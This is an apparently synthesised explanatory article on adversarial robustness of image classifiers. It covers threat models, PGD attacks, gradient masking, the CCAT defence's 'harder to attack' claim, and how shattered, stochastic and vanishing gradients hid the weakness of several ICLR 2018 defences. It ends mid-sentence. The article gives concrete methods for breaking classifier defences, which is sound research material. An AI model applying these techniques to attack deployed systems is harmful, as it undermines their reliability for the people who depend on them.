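# Harder to attack or more robust? How to tell gradient masking from real adversarial robustness

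## What robustness means and what an attack can show

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known cases are images. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows two pictures of a stop sign that look the same to a person, but a neural network labels one of them a yield sign. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the phenomenon to work on spam filters in 2004 and to theory from 1988. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to produce such inputs against neural networks.

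Researchers have since proposed many defences, meaning ways of training a model or processing its inputs that should make it robust to such changes, but most of them eventually failed. NIST describes a history in which researchers published defences after testing them against fairly weak attacks, and others then broke them with stronger ones. So when a defence scores well in a test, the attack may have failed because few adversarial examples exist or because it searched for them badly.

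### What the attacker may do

Whether a model is robust depends on what the attacker may do, which is specified in a threat model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could swap the picture for another one.

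The goal is usually any wrong label (an untargeted attack) and sometimes one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). The capability is usually a limit on the size of the change, written ε. Take an image from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes on which researchers run many of these tests. It has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so to the model it is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. An L-infinity limit of ε = 8/255 means that no single number may move by more than 8 of those 255 steps, about 3% of the range. A mid-grey value of 128 may end up anywhere from 120 to 136. All 3,072 numbers may move at once, though, each in its own direction. With 17 whole-number choices for each, one image has up to 17 to the power 3,072 permitted versions, a number with about 3,780 digits, and to a person nearly all of them look like the original. (Some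 papers divide by 256 and write the same limit as 0.031.)

An L2 limit instead bounds the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a larger change to one number leaves less room to change the others. On a CIFAR-10 image with values scaled from 0 to 1, an L2 limit of 0.5 allows a single number to change by half its range, or every number to change by about 2.3 steps on the original 0-to-255 scale. Robustness under one limit does not carry over to another. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note that training on L-infinity adversarial examples alone gives only limited protection under other distance measures.

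These limits are crude. People can't see the difference when a whole picture shifts by one pixel, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) points out that the shift generally produces a huge L2 distance and so falls outside the threat model. Carlini and colleagues accept that the limits do not match real threats well, but defend them because they are precise and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

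The remaining part is the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, its weights, its gradients and the details of the defence. If the defence uses fresh random numbers for each input, the attacker knows their distribution but not the draws. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or has no access to it at all. Testers normally assume white-box access, even where a real attacker would have less. The reason comes from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows the system and keep only a replaceable key secret. A white-box attacker can also do everything a black-box attacker can, so a model that is truly robust to white-box attacks is robust to black-box attacks too.

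### Robust error and how testers estimate it

For a classifier f, inputs x with correct labels y, and changes δ, robust error is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\ne y\}\Big]$$

The term in the brackets is 1 if at least one permitted change makes the model wrong on that input, and 0 if none does. Robust error is the average of this term over the test inputs, and robust accuracy is 1 minus robust error.

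Unlike the average, the maximum is hard to estimate from a sample. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails one time in a billion, so a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. An attacker who searches deliberately needs to find only that one failure. Testers can't try every permitted version of an image, and calculating the maximum exactly is usually intractable, so they search for the worst change they can find.

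The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established it as the reference attack.

1. Pick a random starting point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each of the 3,072 numbers it gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss.
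4. Keep only the sign of each entry and move every number by a fixed step α in that direction.
5. Project: pull any number that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit, and clip it to the valid pixel range.
6. Repeat from the loss computation for a set number of iterations.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, L for the loss and θ for the model's weights, each iteration is

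$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)$$

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against an attack with 7 steps of size 2 and ε = 8, both in units of 1/255. Their hardest test used 20 steps. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single step of size ε.

The random start matters because the loss has many separate peaks within the permitted region, and the search climbs whichever is nearby. A restart is another run from a new starting point. The tester counts an image as broken if any run breaks it.

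The same search also serves as a defence. Adversarial training (AT) runs PGD on each batch of training data and updates the weights on the results, which amounts to solving

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The attacker tries to solve the inner maximization, and the defender the outer minimization. PGD solves the inner problem only approximately, and the rest of the discussion depends on that fact.

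### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

Robustness depends on whether any permitted version of an image fools the model, but an attack shows only what one search found. If the attack respects the threat model, any altered image it returns is one of the permitted versions, so if that image fools the model, the maximum in the formula is 1. If it does not, the maximum may be 0 or 1. The measured error is therefore never larger than the true robust error on the same inputs, so the measured robust accuracy is never lower than the true value. A poor attack can make a model look more robust than it is.

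The bound changed when Mądry and colleagues varied only the effort they put into attacking one adversarially trained network. They tested it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| PGD steps | Runs per image | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

Every row of the table tests the same network, so its true robust accuracy is the same in each. The table shows only that this accuracy was at most 89.3%. The paper's CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against the single-step attack, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20 steps.

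This is unlike ordinary test accuracy, where a finite sample errs in both directions and a larger sample cures the error. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, make the contrast explicit: the loss measured under an attack is biased downwards from the true worst case, and more test images do nothing about it. They call the gap the model's obscurity to that attack. (Sampling error comes on top. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) tests each model on 100 images, a sample on which a score near 50% is uncertain by about ten points either way.)

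The gap can be very large. Uesato and colleagues attacked several published defences again, using a search that estimates the slope of the loss from the model's outputs instead of computing gradients. The accuracy under attack of PixelDefend, a CIFAR-10 defence, fell from 75% to below 10%. That of a denoising defence on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, fell from 75% to zero. Adversarial training had started at only 47% on CIFAR-10 but barely changed, so the second attack reversed the ranking of the two CIFAR-10 defences.

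An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists within the limit for that input, or because one exists and the search missed it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) states that a failed attack alone cannot guarantee the first explanation. There is some evidence that PGD is a good search on adversarially trained networks. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though they granted that isolated maxima with higher loss might exist. Their conjecture is reasonable for networks with informative gradients, but it gives little assurance about other networks.

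*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) observes that a single adversarial example cannot refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy, because the claim already allows for failures on half the inputs. Refuting it takes another attack that lowers that figure. A single counterexample would, however, refute a certificate, which is a proof that no adversarial example exists for a given input.

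### Gradient masking

A search usually misses adversarial examples that exist because it follows gradients that are not useful. Papernot and colleagues named this gradient masking. They applied the term to defences that build a model without useful gradients, and argued that an attacker can use other means to find the directions in which such a model is sensitive.

Suppose we round any image classifier's output so that the top class gets probability 1 and every other class gets 0. The classifier still assigns the same label to every image, so it has the same adversarial examples. But its output is now flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. Measured robust accuracy jumps to roughly the accuracy on images with a little random noise. An attacker who knows about the rounding can remove it, run PGD on the original classifier and find the same adversarial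 examples as before.

Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation, a training method that flattens a network's response around its training points. The single-step gradient attack failed when they ran it directly on the defended network. They then queried that network for labels, used the labels to train an undefended imitation, ran the same attack on the imitation, and fed the resulting images to the defended network. The defended network misclassified these images at every distillation strength they tested, which showed that it had adversarial examples the direct attack had missed.

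The same paper also reports results for networks trained on single-step adversarial examples. When the changes used in training were small (ε = 0.15), a direct attack at ε = 0.3 succeeded on 10% of images and a black-box attack through an imitation of the network succeeded on 39%, which the researchers took as a sign of masking. With larger changes in training (ε = 0.3), the figures were 0.9% and 1.3%, and they concluded that this version did stop the black-box attack. Both attacks took a single step. A year later, Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on large single-step changes had no robustness to PGD. Although one of the earlier attacks was white-box and the other black-box, both most likely failed because they were weak.

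Athalye and colleagues use a narrower term, obfuscated gradients, for masking that results from how a defence is built rather than from training. Such a defence shatters the gradients, randomises them, or makes them vanish or explode. In either case, Carlini and colleagues note, the failure of a gradient-based attack does not mean that the space of adversarial changes has shrunk. Masking remains a problem. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), a study of an older family of classifiers, compares PGD with a gradient-free attack and reports masking in one of the models it covers.

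### Three meanings of "harder to attack"

"Harder to attack" may mean that fewer of a model's inputs have adversarial examples within the limit, that its adversarial examples require larger changes to the input, or that they take longer to find.

"Fewer" and "larger" both describe the smallest change to each input that makes the model wrong. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs for which that change exceeds ε. Plotting robust accuracy against ε gives a falling curve, and a model that is better in either sense has a higher curve somewhere. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) plots such a curve for CIFAR-10 networks from ε = 2/255 to 64/255. It measures the curve with PGD, which gives an upper bound on robust accuracy at each point. The true curve is a property of the model, and a model whose true curve is higher is more robust.

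"Longer to find" describes the effort a search takes, in iterations, restarts, queries, computing time or human work. That effort depends on both the model and the search. The rounded classifier above has the same curve as the original, but plain PGD would never succeed against it, however long it ran, while an attacker who removes the rounding needs only the usual effort.

There is still some reason to measure how much computation an attack needs, since real attackers have limited computing power. Mądry and colleagues compare an attacker restricted to gradients with the attacker of modern cryptography, whom designers allow only a feasible amount of computation. The comparison is of limited help because a cryptographer's claim of security covers every feasible algorithm, including ones nobody has thought of, and rests on a mathematical problem that many people have tried to solve. A count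 of PGD iterations covers only PGD, with one loss function and one step size. Whether a high count is still some evidence of robustness is disputed. The question arises with confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), a defence from Stutz, Hein and Schiele's *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2020). CCAT teaches a network to give low confidence on adversarial examples so that it can decline to answer.

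## The claim that CCAT is harder to attack

Ordinary adversarial training (AT) trains a network to give the correct class, at full confidence, on every version of a training image within a limit ε. It sets no target beyond that limit, and Stutz and colleagues found that adversarial examples often lie just outside it. They trained one such network on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers in ten digit classes, with an L-infinity limit of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 (between 7 and 8 of the 255 steps). Its robust error was 56.0% at that limit, 88.4% at twice the limit and 99.4% under an L2 limit of 2, even though the network could reject low-confidence inputs.

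They attribute this to the high confidence itself. No network can sensibly be certain about every possible image, so it makes little sense to extend high confidence from the training region to the rest of the input space. Giving every class equal probability, which amounts to "don't know", makes sense almost anywhere. CCAT therefore trains the network to become less confident as an image moves away from the original, in the hope that confidence stays low past ε and the system can refuse to answer there.

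### How the training works

A classifier outputs one probability for each class, and its confidence is the largest of them. CCAT changes the attack and the label used in adversarial training.

1. Split the batch of images in half and leave one half clean.
2. For each image in the other half, search within ε for the change that gives the highest probability to any wrong class.
3. Measure the size of that change, meaning the largest change to any single number in the image.
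4. Replace the image's label with a mix of the true class and an even split over all classes. The larger the change, the more even the mix.
5. Update the weights on both halves, with ordinary labels for the clean images and mixed labels for the attacked ones.

With f_k for the probability of class k and y for the true class, the search in step 2 is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \max_{k\ne y} f_k(x+\delta)$$

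The usual PGD attack raises the cross-entropy loss, which amounts to lowering the probability of the true class. Against CCAT this is the wrong goal, because it tends to produce images on which the network is wrong but unsure, and the system rejects those. The mixed label for K classes is

$$\tilde y=\lambda\,\mathrm{onehot}(y)+(1-\lambda)\frac{1}{K},\qquad \lambda=\Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

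Here onehot(y) puts 1 on the true class and 0 on the rest, and λ is the weight of the true label. Stutz and colleagues call the formula for λ the power transition and set ρ, which controls how fast λ falls, to 10. With ε = 0.03 and ten classes, the targets come out like this:

| Size of change | λ | Target for the true class | Target for each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.003 | 0.349 | 0.414 | 0.065 |
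| 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

A change of 0.003 is less than one of the 255 steps, yet the target for the true class has already dropped from 1 to 0.414. Halfway to the limit, the target is almost uniform. The network therefore learns to be confident only in a very small region around each training image. The clean half of the batch is necessary because the labels of most attacked images contain almost no information about the true class, so training on them alone would do little to teach the network the classes.

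A small proof in the paper shows that the softer label can improve accuracy. Suppose two points lie exactly ε apart and belong to different classes, and the first occurs with probability p₀. An attacker is allowed to change either point into the other, so AT trains the model to give both labels at both points. Its lowest possible error is min(p₀, 1 − p₀), or 30% if p₀ = 0.3, which it reaches by giving the same answer everywhere. CCAT gets both points right as long as λ at distance ε is below the smaller of p₀/(1 − p₀) and (1 − p₀)/p₀, which is 0.43 in this example. The power transition makes λ zero at that distance, so the condition always holds. CCAT also had a lower error than AT on clean CIFAR-10 images with no rejection, at 10.1% against 16.6% for AT with half-clean batches. Ordinary training had an error of 8.3%.

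### Rejection and the error measure

After training, Stutz and colleagues choose a confidence threshold τ below which the system refuses to answer. They take held-out clean images that the network classifies correctly and set τ so that at least 99% of them pass. They don't use attacked images to choose τ. On SVHN, τ is about 0.6 for CCAT. They set the threshold for AT networks by the same rule, which makes the comparison fair.

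Standard robust error has no place for refusals, so they define a version that does. With c(x) for the confidence and f(x) for the predicted class, the confidence-thresholded robust error is

$$\mathrm{RErr}(\tau)=\frac{\sum_n \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon,\;c(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau}\mathbf{1}\{f(x_n+\delta)\ne y_n\}}{\sum_n \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\{c(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau\}}$$

The numerator is the number of test images with at least one permitted version that passes the threshold and that the network gets wrong. The denominator is the number of test images with at least one permitted version that passes, whether or not the network gets it right. At τ = 0 every version passes, and the formula gives ordinary robust error. In practice, the testers check only the clean image and the most confident wrong version that their attacks found.

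Suppose that 98 of 100 clean images pass the threshold and the network misclassifies 2 of them. The attacks then find confident wrong versions of 36 of the 96 it got right, and of 1 of the 2 images that had not passed. The error is (2 + 36 + 1) / (98 + 1) = 39/99, or 39.4%. A refusal never counts as an error, even if the network would have classified the unaltered image correctly. An attacker who only wants the system to stop answering can therefore succeed without raising the error.

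CCAT depends heavily on its rejection threshold. Without rejection, an attack that maximizes wrong-class confidence raised its robust error to 91.0% on SVHN and 95.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 56.9% and 61.3% for AT. With rejection, the same attack reached 38.5% and 63.0% on CCAT. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training and Detection*, a November 2019 preprint by Stutz, Hein and Schiele, reported errors of 97.8% and 96.7% without rejection when all its attacks were pooled. So nearly every test image has a permitted version that a CCAT network gets wrong. The network is protected only by its low confidence on most of these versions, so "harder to attack" can only mean that confident mistakes are harder to find.

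The 2020 results under all attacks are mixed when both methods use rejection. All figures are robust errors, and the AT column is for half-clean batches.

| Test | AT | CCAT |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity 0.3 (used in training) | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| SVHN, L-infinity 0.03 (used in training) | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| SVHN, L-infinity 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| SVHN, L2 limit of 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.03 (used in training) | 62.7% | 68.4% |
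| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.06 | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 limit of 2 | 98.4% | 52.2% |

Under the limit used in training, CCAT beats AT only on SVHN. Its main advantage is against kinds of change that neither method trained on, which it was designed to handle. The figures behind the "harder to attack" claim come mostly from SVHN, the dataset on which CCAT does best. A stricter threshold, which lets the system reject 5% of correctly classified clean images instead of 1%, lowers the error on SVHN only from 39.1% to 36.5%. Most of the confident mistakes that the attacks found must therefore be well above the threshold.

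### PGD with backtracking

To attack CCAT, Stutz and colleagues run PGD on the confidence in a wrong class, the same objective as in training. They add momentum, so that each step blends 90% of the previous direction with 10% of the new one. They also add a check that they call backtracking:

1. Compute the next step from the gradient and the momentum.
2. Apply it on trial, pull the result back within ε, and run the network once more to read off the new confidence.
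3. If the confidence in a wrong class has gone up, keep the step. If not, discard it and divide the step size by 1.1.

The step size starts at 0.001 and shrinks separately for each image, reaching about 0.0004 after ten failed trials. The attack returns the best image from the whole run. Plain PGD takes every step whether or not it helps, and on SVHN the confidence then swung up and down instead of climbing. The trial in step 2 requires an extra pass through the network, so the comparisons use 40 iterations with backtracking as the equivalent of 60 without.

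The starting point also changes. Besides random starts, the attack begins one run from the unaltered image, which is called a zero start.

### How much effort the attacks needed

For L-infinity limits the 2020 evaluation used seven attacks. They add up to 84 runs per image if one leaves out an attack that merely tries 5,000 random changes. Fifty runs were PGD on the cross-entropy loss, 11 were PGD on wrong-class confidence, and 23 were black-box attacks. On 1,000 SVHN test images, the robust errors were:

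| | Best single run | Second-best run | Fifth-best run | All runs together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 52.1% | 52.0% | 51.4% | 56.0% |
| CCAT | 23.6% | 13.7% | 12.5% | 39.1% |

One good run against AT reaches 93% of the error that all the runs reach together. The best run against CCAT, which uses 1,000 iterations of PGD on wrong-class confidence from a zero start, reaches only 60%. The other 15.5 percentage points of error come from images that only other runs broke.

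The figure of 84 overstates the useful effort, though, because a handful of runs with the right objective caused most of the errors against CCAT. In the 2019 preprint, which breaks the results down by attack, the cross-entropy runs together reached an error of 2.6% against CCAT on SVHN, compared with 43.2% against AT. PGD maximizing wrong-class confidence reached 38.5% against CCAT on its own, the same as all the attacks combined.

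Stutz and colleagues also varied that attack's settings one at a time, again on SVHN. Each row below shows the results of running the attack once per image.

| Attack on wrong-class confidence | AT | CCAT |
|---|---|---|
| 40 iterations, zero start | 38.4% | 4.0% |
| 200 iterations, zero start | 46.2% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 iterations, zero start | 49.9% | 22.8% |
| 2,000 iterations, zero start | 50.1% | 23.3% |
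| 2,000 iterations, one random start | 51.8% | 5.2% |
| 60 iterations, zero start, no backtracking | 37.7% | 2.6% |
| 300 iterations, zero start, no backtracking | 38.1% | 2.6% |

Increasing the attack from 200 to 1,000 iterations raises AT's error by 3.7 points and more than quadruples CCAT's error. A random start works slightly better than a zero start against AT but is nearly useless against CCAT. One likely reason is that a random start often lands where the confidence is almost flat, so the attack has almost no gradient to follow.

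The 2.6% in the last two rows probably means that the attack added no errors. CCAT's error on clean SVHN images after rejection is 2.1% on a larger sample, and several quite different attacks in the preprint also give exactly 2.6%. The runs in those two rows were short, so the fair comparison is with the 4.0% and 5.0% that the attack reached using backtracking and equal compute, not with the 22.8% from 1,000 iterations. The table doesn't show how a long run without backtracking would have done.

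The iteration counts are also uncertain. The preprint gives exactly the same SVHN errors but labels the two longest zero-start runs 2,000 and 4,000 iterations instead of 1,000 and 2,000. One set of labels is presumably wrong, so the point at which the attack begins to work on CCAT could be off by a factor of two. CCAT's error also jumps on CIFAR-10 in the preprint, from 16.2% at 200 iterations to 40.2% in the next longer run, while AT's stays at about 61% from 40 iterations on.

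In the preprint, Stutz and colleagues kept adding iterations until the error stopped rising. On SVHN, the error from a single run levels off at about 23%, but all the runs together reach 39.1%. More iterations from one starting point can therefore stop finding errors while the network still has others.

### What the authors claim

Beneath the comparison of 84 runs, Stutz and colleagues write that CCAT is "more difficult to 'crack'", and in the main text that it is "significantly 'harder' to attack than AT". The inner quotation marks are theirs. In the supplement, they attribute this to the objective that the attacker has to climb, which "becomes more complex" than under AT. In the preprint, they write a little more exactly that high-confidence adversarial examples are more difficult to find against CCAT, and they present the long search as a sign of the "immense effort" they had put into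 attacking their own defence.

None of these passages contains the word "computationally". They compare trained networks under one set of attacks. Almost any competent run comes close to the worst case for AT, while doing so for CCAT takes many iterations, backtracking, a suitable starting point and several restarts. The experiments support this claim, which is much weaker than a lower bound on the work any attacker must do. The paper does not argue outright that the effort proves robustness, and relies instead on the error that remains after all the runs. Still, the remark about cracking reads as a point in the defence's favour, and a reader could easily take it as evidence of robustness.

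Two years later, Stutz included the work in a doctoral thesis, *Understanding and Improving Robustness and Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2022). In the seventh chapter, Stutz describes the same attack, calls backtracking "simple but crucial", and discusses later results. Stutz adds in the abstract that even robust models come with no guarantee of safe deployment.

### The case against gradient masking

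If CCAT merely hid its gradients, many confident mistakes could exist despite its low error. Stutz and colleagues wrote in the preprint that their black-box attacks ensure that the defence avoids gradient masking. The main text of the 2020 paper no longer has that sentence, but the tests remain, and they are more thorough than those used on many defences that later failed.

All the L-infinity attacks except PGD on the cross-entropy loss maximise confidence in a wrong class, which is the right objective for attacking CCAT. Five of the seven attacks are black-box, and only one of those five estimates gradients. The others change the image by trial and error, so misleading gradients cannot affect them. If such gradients were hindering PGD, we would expect these attacks to find adversarial examples that PGD missed. But they did far worse than PGD, with an error of 6.3% against PGD's 38.5% on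 SVHN in the preprint, and 0.3% against 7.1% on MNIST in the 2020 paper.

Stutz and colleagues also score CCAT strictly. For each test image, they pool the results of every attack and restart and keep only the misclassified version with the highest confidence. This raises the figure from 23.6% for the best run to 39.1% overall. Reporting each attack separately would have made CCAT look much better.

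A black-box attack that works by trial and error also needs some sign of progress, and where the model's confidence is flat it gets little more guidance than PGD does. Its failure on SVHN is therefore compatible with gradient masking, which weakens the black-box argument.

The CIFAR-10 results in the preprint are also less reassuring than those on SVHN. At ε = 0.03, PGD on wrong-class confidence reached an error of 63.0% against CCAT, and all attacks together reached 67.9%, so the other attacks broke some images that PGD missed. At ε = 0.06, PGD reached 66.8% and the black-box attacks reached 87.0%, so PGD missed a large share of the confident mistakes that were possible within that limit. Against AT, PGD was stronger than the black-box attacks, as expected, with an error of 92.1% compared with 87.1%.

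The SVHN results have a similar oddity. A limit of 0.06 permits every change that 0.03 permits and many more, so the true error cannot fall when the limit doubles. Yet the measured error under PGD on wrong-class confidence fell from 38.5% to 36.8%. When the system could reject 2% of correctly classified clean images instead of 1%, doubling the limit lowered even the pooled error across all attacks, from 36.5% to 34.8%. The 2020 version used a revised set of attacks, and its pooled error rose with the limit. At ε = 0.06 it was 53.1%, compared with 46.0% in the preprint. These failures concern a wider limit than the one in the headline comparison, but they show that the earlier attacks could miss many confident mistakes on this kind of network.

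### Two readings of the numbers

Confident mistakes may really be scarce in a CCAT network. Training lowers the confidence almost everywhere near an image, perhaps leaving only a few small regions where the network is wrong with high confidence. Any search would then need many attempts to find one because there are so few, and the 39.1% on SVHN would be close to the true value. The poor results of the black-box attacks on SVHN are consistent with this explanation.

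The confident mistakes may instead be about as common as in an AT network, but surrounded by regions of flat confidence that give the search no direction. The measured error would then depend mainly on how good the search is. The SVHN figures fit this account too: 2.6% for short runs without backtracking, about 23% for a long run with backtracking and a zero start, and 39.1% for all runs together. Each improvement to the attack raised the error, and a further improvement might raise it again.

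Both accounts predict slow progress, sensitivity to the starting point and a need for restarts, so the effort figures can't be used to decide between them. They do matter for the comparison with AT. Both robust errors are lower bounds on the true values, but the bound for AT is probably tighter. The best runs against AT agree to within a point and come close to the pooled result, which suggests that its true error is not far above 56.0%. The runs against CCAT disagree widely, so its true error could be well above 39.1%. CCAT's 17-point lead on SVHN may therefore be partly due to the attacks missing more adversarial examples against CCAT. Measuring how much of the lead is robustness would require a search that works even where confidence is flat.

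## How a defence can hide its gradients

The gradient that PGD follows can be zero, random or misleading. These faults have different causes, so an attacker has to identify the fault before trying to get around it.

To see how common the three kinds of obfuscated gradients were, Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They excluded two defences with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. They attacked each defence within the threat model of its own paper, so its designers could not object that the attack made larger changes than the paper allowed.

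Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a variant of it that claimed only about 15% at half the usual perturbation limit.

One of the seven may not belong in the count, because its designers told Athalye and colleagues that they had not meant it as a defence. It detects adversarial examples by measuring how far an input lies from its neighbours. Without it the count is six of eight, still a poor record for papers that all argued for robustness to adaptive attacks.

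### Shattered gradients

A gradient is shattered when it does not exist or is incorrect, usually because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative. Rounding is the simplest such step. Take a classifier with two inputs, a and b, that outputs "yes" when the score 2a − b is positive and "no" when it is negative. At (0.5, 0.7) the score is 0.3, and an attacker wants to push it below zero by changing each input by at most 0.16. The gradient of the score is (2, −1) everywhere, so the attacker lowers a and raises b. After four steps of 0.04 in each input, they reach (0.34, 0.86), where the score is −0.18.

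Now suppose a defence rounds both inputs to one decimal before computing the score.

| Point | Score | Score after rounding | Gradient after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.70) | 0.30 | 0.3 | (0, 0) |
| (0.46, 0.74) | 0.18 | 0.3 | (0, 0) |
| (0.42, 0.78) | 0.06 | 0.0 | (0, 0) |
| (0.38, 0.82) | −0.06 | 0.0 | (0, 0) |
| (0.34, 0.86) | −0.18 | −0.3 | (0, 0) |

After a tiny change, 0.5 still rounds to 0.5, so the rounded score stays the same and its gradient is zero. The only exceptions are halfway points such as 0.45, where the score jumps and has no derivative. PGD that starts at (0.5, 0.7) takes steps of size zero, so it stays there no matter how many iterations it runs. Yet the change that fooled the original classifier also fools the rounded one.

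Rounding the inputs shifts the boundary between the two answers slightly, which makes some points slightly safer and others slightly less safe. From (0.5, 0.7), the smallest change that flips the answer grows from just over 0.10 to just over 0.15. From (0.36, 0.64), it shrinks from about 0.027 to just over 0.01. Rounding also removes the gradient almost everywhere.

Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences, works in a similar way. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, every value above 0.6 and up to 0.7 becomes 1111110000. The designers knew ordinary gradient descent could not handle such values, so they wrote a special attack for them. Against that attack, a CIFAR-10 network with the encoding alone kept 50% accuracy at a limit of 0.031, and one that also had adversarial training kept 80%. Athalye and colleagues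 replaced each jump with a smooth ramp when they computed the gradient, and the two figures fell to 0% and 30%.

The 30% is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the designers' attack, which they had also used in training. Masking can therefore make a network less robust when the defence includes adversarial training, because the search for adversarial examples during training also gets stuck and the network is never trained on the harder ones.

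Other input transformations have the same effect. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of JPEG compression, which rounds the numbers that describe an image and so blocks the gradient while barely altering the picture. A shattered gradient can also be nonzero. Athalye and colleagues include defences whose operations are all differentiable but where following the gradient does not lead to the highest loss.

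### Stochastic gradients

Some defences draw fresh random numbers for every input, so the attacker gets a different gradient each time. One of the seven enlarges each 299 × 299 pixel ImageNet picture to a random size, then pads it with zeros to 331 × 331, placing the picture at a random position. There are about 12,500 combinations of size and position.

The gradient for one combination is correct only for that combination. Suppose that raising a certain pixel value helps the attacker in 55% of the combinations and hurts in the other 45%. A 20-step attack that uses one random combination per step will on average move the value up 11 times and down 9 times, for a net gain of two steps. The standard deviation of that net gain is about 4.5 steps, more than twice the gain itself. The attack therefore makes no reliable progress in the better direction, which averaging the gradient over many random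 combinations would reveal.

The designers of this defence tried to deal with the problem by attacking a small, fixed set of combinations at once. Their strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy on images that the network originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found that the designers' attack had overfitted to its fixed set. They sampled from the full range of combinations instead, and accuracy fell to 0% at a limit of 0.031, even though they counted an image as broken only if the network misclassified it all ten times. The designers had mistaken the heavy computation needed for one method of attack for a property of the defence.

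Stochastic activation pruning switches off neurons at random. Its designers tested it only with single-step attacks, each based on one random draw. The defence also divided by numbers very close to zero, which made some gradients explode. When Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step and dealt with the division, accuracy fell to 0% at the same perturbation limit.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

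PixelDefend cleans an image before passing it to a classifier. It uses a generative model, trained to estimate how probable an image is, to rebuild it value by value, choosing values near the originals that make the whole image more probable. Each choice depends on the earlier ones, so to compute the gradient, an attacker has to work back through a long chain of model evaluations, as if through one extremely deep network.

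The gradient of such a chain is a product with one factor per stage. If every factor is 0.9, the product of a thousand is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶, which a computer using 32-bit numbers stores as zero, so PGD does not move the input. If every factor is 1.1, the product is about 2 × 10⁴¹, which is too large to store, so PGD receives infinities or meaningless values.

PixelDefend cleans each image before passing it to a classifier. Its designers considered attacking the whole system but ruled this out because of vanishing gradients and the computation required. They reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary classifier and perturbations limited to 0.031. Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradient of the cleaning stage instead of computing it, and accuracy fell to 9%. PixelDefend also added no robustness to an adversarially trained classifier.

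Defense-GAN, which Athalye and colleagues broke only partly, uses a similar idea. It searches for the nearest picture that a generator (a network trained to produce realistic images) can make, and classifies that picture in place of the input. They found adversarial examples among the generator's own pictures. A perfect search would return these unchanged, so the defence would not stop them if it worked as designed. The actual search is imperfect and often returns a different picture, which makes the attack fail. Their best attack on MNIST succeeded on 45% of images, leaving an accuracy of 55%. That accuracy is hard to interpret because it seems to depend on errors in the search.

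### Numerical saturation

A network can also lose its gradient without any unusual component, simply by being very confident. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities. With two classes, let m be the margin by which the true class's logit exceeds the other one. The cross-entropy loss and its slope are

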